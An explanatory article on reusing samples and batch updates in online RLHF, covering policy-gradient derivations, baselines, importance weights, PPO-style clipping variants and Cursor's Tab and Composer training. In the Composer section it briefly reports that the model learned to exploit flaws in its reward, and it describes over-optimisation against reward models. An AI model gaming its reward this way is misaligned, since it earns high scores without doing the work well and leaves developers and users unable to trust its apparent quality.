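# Sample reuse and batch updating in online reinforcement learning from human feedback

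## What is collected, what it costs, and what reuse means

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI model's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs people like more probable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used RLHF in training ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Sample reuse means training on the same judged output more than once. Batch updating means collecting many judged outputs before updating the model, and often updating it several times from one collection. Both are ways to get more out of data that the basic algorithm throws away. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual practice with language models as drawing fresh outputs, using them for a few gradient steps (small adjustments of the model's parameters), and discarding them.

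### One training cycle

Take a software company whose assistant answers customers' questions. Below each answer are two buttons, accept and reject.

A customer types a question, called the prompt. The assistant is a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it might give. In this role the model is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A response, which many papers call a rollout or trajectory, is one complete answer sampled from the policy. Because responses are sampled, the same prompt may get a different one each time.

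The customer presses a button, and the company converts the click into a reward, such as 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, for instance the average reward of recent responses, to get the advantage. If customers have been accepting 70% of responses, an accepted one has an advantage of +0.3 and a rejected one −0.7. A policy-gradient update then changes the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next customer gets a response from the updated policy. In practice the company would gather a batch of reactions before each update, since a single click carries very little information.

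Cursor, a code editor, runs a cycle like this on the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The policy therefore does best by suggesting only when p is above 25%, a threshold that Cursor chose and built into the reward.

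The company in the example learns only what the customer thought of the answer shown, so a rejection doesn't reveal which answer the customer would have liked. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that shows a gambler the payout of only the lever just pulled. Paid annotators often see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one, which gives a little more information. But Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response may only be the less bad of two wrong answers.

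Most developers cannot have a person judge every response that training needs. Instead, they first collect human judgements and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reward of any response. The reward model then scores responses in the person's place. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, established this approach. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then used it to score responses to 31,000 prompts during reinforcement learning.

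### The objective

Most RLHF algorithms, whatever their differences, aim to maximise the same quantity:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward r of the policy's own responses over all prompts x. In the running example, this is the acceptance rate.

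The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. With β = 0.1 and natural logarithms, a response that training has made ten times as probable as it was under the reference model contributes a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which is nearly a quarter of the reward for an acceptance.

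There are two reasons for this penalty. The model starts out with abilities worth keeping, and a reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones people judged. A policy that drifts far enough may produce responses that score well but that people would dislike. Over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

The first term averages over responses from the current policy, but a stored response came from whatever policy was running when it was generated, known as the logging policy or behaviour policy. The mix of stored responses is therefore slightly wrong for this average. Algorithms that train on stored responses often correct for this with an importance weight, the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The logging policy may differ from batch to batch, unlike the reference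 model, which normally stays fixed.

### Two pairs of words

In online training, data collection continues as the policy changes. In offline training, the dataset is fixed at the start, as when the company trains only on last year's clicks.

Data are on-policy if the current policy generated the responses, and off-policy if an earlier version of it or another policy did.

Online training is often on-policy, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose a company's servers are answering customers with version 40 of the policy while other machines have already trained version 43. The training is online because clicks keep arriving. But those clicks are responses to version 40's answers, so they are off-policy data for an update to version 43, with a staleness of three updates.

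Engineers build systems like this on purpose. In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses while others update the policy, and neither group waits for the other. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes asynchronous RLHF, the subject of a 2024 study by Noukhovitch and colleagues, as "online-but-off-policy learning". *DORA* (2026), which presents a large asynchronous training system, gives the usual safeguard as the inequality v(θ) − v(w) ≤ K, where v(θ) is the version number of the policy in training, v(w) is the version number of the policy that generated the response, and K is the greatest staleness the operator will accept.

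The opposite combination, offline and on-policy, barely exists, because a fixed dataset collected from the current model is on-policy only for the first update. Live products have a milder form of the same problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor) describes releasing a new version of a coding model as often as every five hours, partly to keep the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy".

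Usage in the literature is looser than these definitions. Yang and colleagues class PPO and GRPO, the two most common algorithms, as on-policy even though both can make several updates from one batch. Lambert calls policy-gradient algorithms on-policy in derivation but slightly off-policy in practice. He also notes an even looser usage for human preference data, where "on-policy" means only that the responses came from the current family of models. The strict definition is more useful here because it counts a batch as one update stale after the first update, so the question becomes how much harm that staleness does rather than which label applies.

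### Judgements and responses as separate costs

Each stored record in the example contains the assistant's response and the customer's click. These require different resources to collect, and a method may reduce the need for one without reducing the need for the other.

According to Lambert, one human preference in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and over ten dollars for some prompts, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that human annotation cost 10 to 70 cents per pair of responses and took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. The full annotation effort took fewer than twenty annotators about nine months.

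Slow delivery of human judgements can be as much of a problem as their price. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, that might run for six weeks, with judgements arriving in weekly batches and many of the early ones unusable. A training step takes only seconds or minutes, so training directly on these judgements would mean either waiting for most of the six weeks or updating the policy far beyond the version whose responses people were judging. Users of a live product give judgements for free and much faster, but the new policy has to be deployed to them first. At Cursor, this took Jain and co-authors one and a half to two hours per round.

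Human judgements are also noisy, though Lambert rates them as less biased than an AI judge's. This noise matters for reuse because the errors in a hundred fresh judgements partly cancel out, whereas a hundred passes over one mistaken judgement all push the policy in the same wrong direction.

Generating responses takes computing time because the model has to run once for every token it writes. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that generation can take up most of the time in a training step. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that it took between 58% and 71% of the time over the first twenty steps with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. A few long responses cause much of the waiting. In one step with a Llama model of similar size, 99% of the responses were complete within 30 seconds and the last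 one took about 123 seconds.

Generation does not always take the largest share of training time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models with automatically checked answers. In a short first stage, the larger model spent 23% of its time on generation and 41% on updating the policy. In the second stage, as responses grew longer, generation took 81% of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. Reusing responses helps most when generation dominates in this way. In *REVO* (2026), making ten updates per batch instead of one cut generation's share of the time from about 70% to about 32%. The training signal there came from a stronger model's token probabilities rather than human judgments, so these figures show how reuse can shift the balance but do not predict the size of the shift in RLHF.

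Two measures distinguish these savings. Label efficiency is the performance a method reaches per human judgement, and generation efficiency is its performance per generated response or per unit of computing used for generation.

Suppose the company has 1,000 answers and 1,000 clicks. If it trains for four epochs, meaning four full passes over the batch, it gets roughly four times the updates from the same answers and clicks, and if those updates are useful, both measures improve. If it instead fits a reward model to the clicks and uses it to score 100,000 new answers, it gets much more use out of each click but has to generate a hundred times as much text. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes more generally that reducing annotation can increase the compute needed for generation, since many substitutes for human judgement need several responses to each prompt.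 Choosing better questions to ask people can also raise label efficiency, without any reuse. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that on a small budget, adaptively selecting the pairs to compare worked better than selecting them at random.

| Method | What it keeps | Does it save human judgements? | Does it save generated responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated epochs | The latest batch, for a few more updates | Yes, if people judged the responses directly | Yes |
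| Replay buffer, a store from which training draws again and again | Responses and rewards from many past batches | Yes, if people judged the responses directly | Yes |
| Learning from logs | A deployed system's responses and its users' reactions | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | Past judgements, as training data for a predictor | Yes | No, the policy must still write new responses for it to score |

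The condition in the first two rows matters because when a reward model scores a batch, no human looks at it, so a second pass over that batch saves no human work.

The same holds for much recent language-model training, in which a program supplies the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, all the scoring over 150 steps took about eleven seconds, so reuse here saves only responses. Results from such work are good evidence of how stale a response can get before it does harm. They are weaker evidence of how many times a developer can train on one person's judgement, because developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer to check. Lambert warns in *Lecture 8* of the course based on his book that preferences drift during and after labelling.

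## Why a policy-gradient update uses each reward once

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it for neural networks with random outputs and showed that its updates follow the gradient of the expected reward. For each parameter, this gradient gives the change in average reward for a small increase in that parameter. REINFORCE estimates the gradient from a batch of judged responses and adjusts the parameters slightly to increase the average reward. The estimate is correct on average only if the current policy generated the responses.

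### The derivation

Take a single prompt x and leave out the KL penalty for now. Write θ for the model's parameters and π_θ for the policy they define. The average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

A customer's opinion of a given answer does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when θ does:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This expression is correct but unusable as it stands, because the sum runs over every response the model could write. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the company knows the rewards of only the few that customers saw.

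A rule from calculus, which Lambert's textbook calls the log-derivative trick, gets around this. The gradient of log π is ∇π/π, so ∇π equals π∇log π. Substituting gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last equality is the step that requires samples from the current policy. The sum weights each response by π_θ(y|x), its probability under that policy. If the current policy generates the responses, each one appears with that probability, so a plain average over the batch estimates the sum without explicitly multiplying by π_θ(y|x).

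If the responses came from a logging policy μ instead, they turn up with the frequencies of μ, and the same average estimates

$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

which in general is not the gradient of J. One update is enough to create this mismatch, because the update changes π_θ and the batch stays as it was.

If customers want the same things as before, an answer that a customer accepted yesterday is still acceptable, and its stored reward is still valid. Only the frequencies of the sampled answers are out of date. Methods can therefore correct the frequencies and keep the rewards.

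### What the baseline does

In the running example, the company subtracted a baseline of 0.7 from each click. With current samples this makes no difference on average. For any constant b,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this short proof. As Lambert notes, b can also differ from prompt to prompt. The proof uses the same step as before, though: the weights π_θ must cancel the denominator in ∇π_θ/π_θ, and they do so only if the samples are current.

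The baseline is meant to reduce variance, the scatter of the estimates around their average. A policy with two responses, A and B, is enough to show this. Let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, and let the probability of A be p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), a logistic function of one parameter θ. Then the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for A and −p for B. The average reward is p, and its true gradient is p(1 − p).

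At p = 0.5 the true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a sample of A contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sample of B contributes 0, so the estimates are right on average but each is off by 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, A contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and B contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so the estimate no longer varies between samples.

The effect is much larger when rewards are far from zero. Suppose the company scored an acceptance as 101 and a rejection as 100. Without a baseline, the contributions would be 50.5 and −50. Their average is still 0.25, but reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient would take about 40,000 samples.

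Subtracting the average reward, the obvious baseline, can increase the variance. At p = 0.9, the average reward is 0.9, and subtracting it gives a variance of 0.0576, against 0.0009 with no baseline. The increase comes from the rare samples of B, each of which now contributes 0.81 when the true gradient is 0.09. In this two-response case, the best baseline is 1 − p, or 0.1, which removes the variance. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier experiments in which the variance-minimising baseline beat the average reward.

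The leave-one-out baseline is common with language models. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. Lambert explains that leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

### The same batch, used again

Suppose the company collected its batch when p was 0.5, so half the samples are A and half are B. After some training, p is 0.9, and the company uses the batch again.

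The true gradient is now 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Without a baseline, the old batch gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is too small because A makes up half the batch and nine tenths of what the policy now writes. With a baseline of 0.5, it gives

$$0.5\times0.5\times0.1\;+\;0.5\times(-0.5)\times(-0.9)=0.025+0.225=0.25$$

That estimate is nearly three times the true value. B accounts for nine tenths of the estimate, although the current policy produces B only 10% of the time.

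Importance weights correct the error. A's weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B's is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Without a baseline, the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the baseline of 0.5, A and B each contribute 0.045, and the total is again 0.09.

| Estimate from samples drawn at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
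| Reuse without a baseline | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Reuse with a baseline of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reuse with importance weights | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

The third row never falls, so the update from the old batch increases θ by as much as it did at the start, however close p comes to 1. With current samples, the increase would shrink as p approached 1, because B would almost disappear from the batches.

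Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe the general form of this failure in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. Uncorrected reuse maximises a quantity that grows without limit as the probability of any negatively rewarded response approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering that probability indefinitely, and without safeguards the model eventually degenerates. When they fine-tuned the open language model Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, uncorrected reuse substantially reduced accuracy as training became more off-policy.

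In the example so far, the excessive push goes in the right direction, since A is better. If B's reward is 0.5 instead of 0, the push can go the wrong way. At p = 0.9 the true gradient is 0.045, which still favours A, but reuse without a baseline gives 0.05 − 0.225 = −0.175, so the update makes A less probable. If the company kept training on this batch, p would settle at two thirds, because the policy would come to match the old batch with each response weighted by its reward. With a baseline of 0.75, the batch's average reward, the update is positive again and does not shrink as p rises.

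So the baseline affects only the noise in on-policy training, but it determines where off-policy training ends up. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) derives the final policy for the case where every response has its own adjustable parameter. If the baseline is below the logging policy's average reward, the final policy improves on the logging policy and can still give several responses positive probability. If the baseline is at or above that average, the policy generally collapses onto a single response.

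That response need not be the best one. Suppose the logging policy gives three responses with frequencies of 10%, 60% and 30%, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. With the baseline set to the average reward of 0.58, the formula of Arnal and colleagues puts all the probability on the response worth 0.8, because it was more common than the best one. The best response disappears, and later batches can't bring it back, because the policy no longer writes it. With a baseline of 0.2, training ends at about 13% for the best response and 87% for the second, with an average reward of 0.83. The company could then collect a new batch and continue training. Language models share parameters between responses, so the theorem does not carry over exactly. Still, it gives a reason to give successes more weight than failures when the data are old, because another policy's mistakes may be ones the current policy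 would rarely make.

The KL penalty offers another way to use old samples. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) studied which updates computed from another policy's responses would at least leave the best policy unchanged once training had found it. They proved that, to meet this condition, an update must either use importance weights for whole responses or combine the KL penalty with one particular baseline.

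The two-response policy shows how the penalty can do this. Suppose again that A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, that the reference model gives each half the time, and that β is 0.5. The best policy under the penalised objective then gives A 88% of the time. The reward minus the penalty, r − β log(π/π_ref), is 0.717 for both responses, because A has the higher reward but its probability has risen above the reference model's, while B's has fallen below. With a baseline of 0.717, both advantages are zero, so every term in the batch average is zero however often each response appears.

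This is a weaker property than having the right gradient, because the updates still differ from the true ones during training. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for this method also requires the stored responses to cover whatever any candidate policy might write, which is a demanding condition for a company's logs. They found that lowering the baseline by a constant relaxes this requirement, and the resulting policy is then at least roughly as good as any policy that the stored data cover well. Their theory and that of Arnal and colleagues thus both favour a low baseline for old data.

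### Cursor's Tab

A company can avoid all these complications by collecting new samples for every update. Cursor does this with Tab, its code-completion model. (SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The results here predate the sale.)

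Tab runs at every keystroke and cursor movement, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Its simplified rewards were 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. Adding 0.25 to each would give 1, 0 and 0.25. When the current policy generated the data, both sets of rewards give the same expected update. On a batch from an older policy, the expected updates would differ, because the second set has no negative rewards and so nothing directly makes a rejected suggestion less likely.

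Cursor could have kept using its old clicks by training a separate model to predict acceptance and hide unpromising suggestions. Jain and co-authors cite an outside analysis from 2022, which found that GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a small filter with 11 inputs and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Such a predictor can train on the same stored clicks many times, because the current policy does not need to have produced them. Cursor chose policy gradients because it wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, using what the model already represents about the code.

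Each step requires a new deployment. At one and a half to two hours per round, Cursor can make at most 16 steps a day. If requests arrive at an even rate, 25 to 33 million arrive during one round, though only some lead to a suggestion. Buying even 1% as many judgements from annotators, at Lambert's price of about a dollar each, would cost at least $250,000 per step, so few developers could afford to use human judgements this way.

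The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the improvement came from not showing suggestions that users would have rejected. The company reported these figures itself and published neither the underlying acceptance rate nor a comparison with a model trained several times on the same clicks. The result therefore shows that single use can work at this scale, but it doesn't show whether reuse would have done worse.

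*A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a 2025 report by RLinf, which develops an open training framework, describes an attempt to reproduce the method. RLinf did not have enough real users, so it had another language model score each completion from 0 to 10. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Since an AI judge supplied both the training reward and the test score, some of the gain may be specific to that judge, and the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react.

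### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands over many steps. Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters once. Cursor then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good.

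In an A/B test, which compares groups of users who receive different versions, the method increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%. These too are the company's own results, reported without sample sizes or margins of error. Lasting edits and fewer dissatisfied messages are only indirect evidence of good work. Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

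Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for staying nearly on-policy. First, rewards from live users are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress even with current data, and old data would add another difficulty. Second, reusing data would raise the risk of strengthening a behaviour past the point where it helps. The two-response example shows one way this can happen, because the old batch pushes the policy as hard at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5.

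Waiting for users wastes computing capacity. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, calls the live method "pretty inefficient". Each step has to be very large, and the processors sit idle for long periods between steps. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for the training, adds that a live user reacts to only one response per prompt. In a simulated coding task, the model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same problem, and comparing them gives a much more precise signal. With only one response per prompt, live training can't use a leave-one-out baseline, which makes noisy rewards harder to deal with.

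For these reasons, most of Composer 2's reinforcement learning took place in simulation. Even there, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company never trained on the same prompt twice. But it trained asynchronously, and it limited instability mainly by keeping the responses as close to on-policy as it could. The machines generating a long response can load new parameters partway through, so its later tokens come from a more recent policy than its earlier ones.

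Exact on-policy data are hard to get even with no delay between generation and training. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model perform the same calculation in slightly different ways, so rounding errors give them different probabilities for the same token. Composer 2 is especially sensitive to this because it sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts it uses. To address this, Cursor records which experts each token uses during generation and uses the same ones during training.

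Dzhulgakov estimates that running generation and training in parallel might reduce the quality of the updates by a few percent, but that keeping all the processors busy more than makes up for this loss.

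## Several updates from one batch: reweighting and clipping

In the two-response example, importance weights corrected an old batch exactly. The same correction is valid for a language model, but there the weight of a response is a product of one ratio for each of its L tokens:

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

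Here μ is the logging policy and y_{<t} denotes the tokens before position t. Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If training has made every token of a 200-token answer 2% more probable, the answer's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it has made every token of another 200-token answer 2% less probable, that answer's weight is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. A customer's click on the first answer then counts roughly 3,000 times as much as a click on the second.

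The weighted average is still right on average, but it scatters widely because a few responses decide the result. The effective sample size measures how much of the batch is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise average. Ten clicks with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one click has a weight of 9 and the other nine have weights of 0.1, it falls to 1.2, and most of the information from the customers' clicks is wasted.

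This problem quickly gets worse as responses get longer. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around a common average with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token has become about 10% more or less probable. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, the effective sample size for responses of L tokens is about e^(−0.01L) of the batch. That is 14% for 200 tokens and 0.005% for 1,000, where the company would need some 22,000 old answers to match one fresh one. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of open training software, puts a single response to a mathematics or coding task at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Whole-response weights are therefore practical only while the policy has barely changed.

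### How PPO reuses a batch

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, avoids the product by giving each token its own ratio, and it ignores tokens whose probabilities have already moved far enough. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the training loop. With the usual division into minibatches, it runs as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy, π_old. Generate a batch of responses with it and store the probability of every token.
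2. Score the responses and compute the advantages. PPO takes its baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far.
3. Split the batch into minibatches. For each one, compute every token's ratio r, its current probability divided by its stored one, and make one update.
4. Repeat step 3 for the chosen number of epochs, then discard the batch and start again.

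For a token with advantage A, each update increases the quantity

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. In the running example, an accepted answer had an advantage of +0.3 and a rejected one −0.7. If every token takes the advantage of its answer, the cases are these:

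| Advantage | Ratio r | rA | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller value | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Raises the token's probability |
| +0.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Raises it |
| +0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 | None |
| −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.56 | −0.56 | None |
| −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.63 | Lowers it |
| −0.7 | 1.5 | −1.05 | −0.84 | −1.05 | Lowers it |

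Where the effect is "none", the smaller value no longer depends on r, so its gradient is zero. A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction indicated by the feedback. If its probability has moved the other way, the token still contributes, and the update can bring the probability back. This limits how far an old batch can push the policy. In the two-response example, a batch collected at p = 0.5 has no further effect once p has passed 0.6.

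Even with clipping, one large update can push a token's ratio well past 1.2, and updates for other tokens can keep moving it because all tokens share the model's parameters. The clip also has no effect on the first update, when every ratio is exactly 1. As Lambert points out, PPO with a single update per batch reduces to an ordinary policy gradient.

The advantages also become outdated, because PPO computes them once per batch and the policy has changed by the last epoch. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats this as a second source of error in addition to policy drift, because the critic's errors and its lag both affect the updates.

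### Token ratios, response ratios and capped weights

A token ratio corrects less than a full importance weight does. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes the ratio as correcting the distribution of the next token after a given beginning. The beginnings still occur as often as they did under the old policy. If all 200 tokens of an answer have a ratio of 1.02, each is well within PPO's clipping range, and the objective does not account for the whole answer having become about 52 times as probable.

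Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the same token ratios and clip, but it has no critic and instead compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes a problem with both algorithms. Among tokens with a positive advantage, those whose probability has already risen most in training get the largest weights, and those whose probability has risen least or fallen get the smallest. This widens the gap between them until the clip removes the tokens with the largest ratios from the update.

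Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, make a more basic objection. An importance weight works by averaging over many samples from the same distribution, and training data contain only one token sampled after each particular beginning. With nothing to average over, they argue, the ratio mostly adds noise, and the noise accumulates over long responses. Their algorithm, GSPO, gives each response a single ratio:

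$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/L}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO applies the clip to s, so the update either includes or excludes a whole response. The clipping range in the GSPO experiments is 0.9997 to 1.0004, much narrower than the roughly 0.8 to 1.27 used for GRPO. A 200-token response can therefore become about 8% more probable or 6% less probable before it is clipped. Because of the exponent 1/L, longer responses can change more in probability. A 10,000-token response can become about 55 times as probable and still be inside the range, so s measures average drift per token and is no longer a true importance weight.

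Zheng and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics and programming tasks and four minibatches per batch. GSPO scored higher with the same amount of compute, although it excluded about a hundred times as many tokens. Like Composer 2, this model uses only a few of its experts for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts activated for a given response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO trained properly only when the developers recorded the old choice of experts and reused it, but GSPO did not need this step.

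It is less clear that the new ratio is responsible for the improvement. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two versions of GSPO on a model of the same type, again in mathematics. One version kept GSPO's weights and clip, the other kept only the clip, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. This result is preliminary and comes from one setting, but it suggests that leaving out responses that have drifted matters more than reweighting those that remain.

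CISPO takes the opposite approach and leaves nothing out. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) after finding that the PPO-style clip removed words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", with which a model turns back to check its reasoning. The starting model rarely wrote these words, so their ratios rose fast. They dropped out after the first update on a batch and contributed nothing to the later ones, in a set-up with 16 rounds of updates per batch. CISPO puts a cap on the weight and keeps the token:

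$$\min(r,\,C)\;A\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The calculation treats the capped weight as a constant. With C = 2, a token with a ratio of 3 from an accepted answer gets a weight of 2, whereas PPO would ignore it. Tokens above the cap get less weight than they should, which introduces a slight bias that MiniMax accepts. On competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a wider clip range, in half the training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) shows that the company still used CISPO for its next generation of models.

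Truncated importance sampling applies the same cap, min(r, C), but developers mostly use it to correct for rounding differences between generation software and training software. Lambert explains that a system can use PPO's ratio to correct for the updates made since the batch began and, at the same time, the truncated weight to correct for the software differences. Open Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, sets C to 2.

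| Method | Weight when every token has a ratio of 1.02 (200 tokens) | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full importance weight | 52 for the response | No bias, but a few responses dominate the average |
| PPO and GRPO | 1.02 for each token | Beginnings keep their old frequencies, and rare tokens soon drop out |
| GSPO | None for an accepted response, which is outside the range | The ratio only approximates a true weight, and much of the batch goes unused |
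| CISPO and truncated weights | 1.02 for each token | Beginnings keep their old frequencies, tokens above the cap count too little, and no clip ends the push |

*Regularized Score Centering* also includes a hybrid in its comparisons. The hybrid computes one ratio for the whole response and either accepts the response with that ratio unmodified or rejects it. This keeps the correct weight for accepted responses but discards the rest.

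### Splitting a batch and repeating it

"Several updates per batch" can mean two different things. In the first, a developer generates N minibatches with one policy and then makes one update on each, so every response is used once. The first update is fully on-policy, and the last uses responses that are N − 1 updates old. This makes better use of the generating machines, because they work through one large batch at a time, and they need new parameters less often. It doesn't reduce the number of responses or judgements needed.

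A developer may also make T updates on the same minibatch. Only this is sample reuse, since each response counts T times.

Ordinary PPO combines the two. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), on training models to use tools, describes a run with 1,280 responses per batch, minibatches of 64 and four epochs. That makes N = 20 and T = 4, for 80 updates per batch. The last update uses responses generated 79 updates earlier.

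Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied N and T separately in *Asynchronous RLHF*. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, using a dataset in which people had compared pairs of summaries. The researchers replaced the human verdicts with those of a 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which they treated as the truth. They then trained a smaller reward model on the gold verdicts and used it to train the policy. This setup reproduces the gap between a learned reward and true quality and makes it measurable, but no person judged any of the results.

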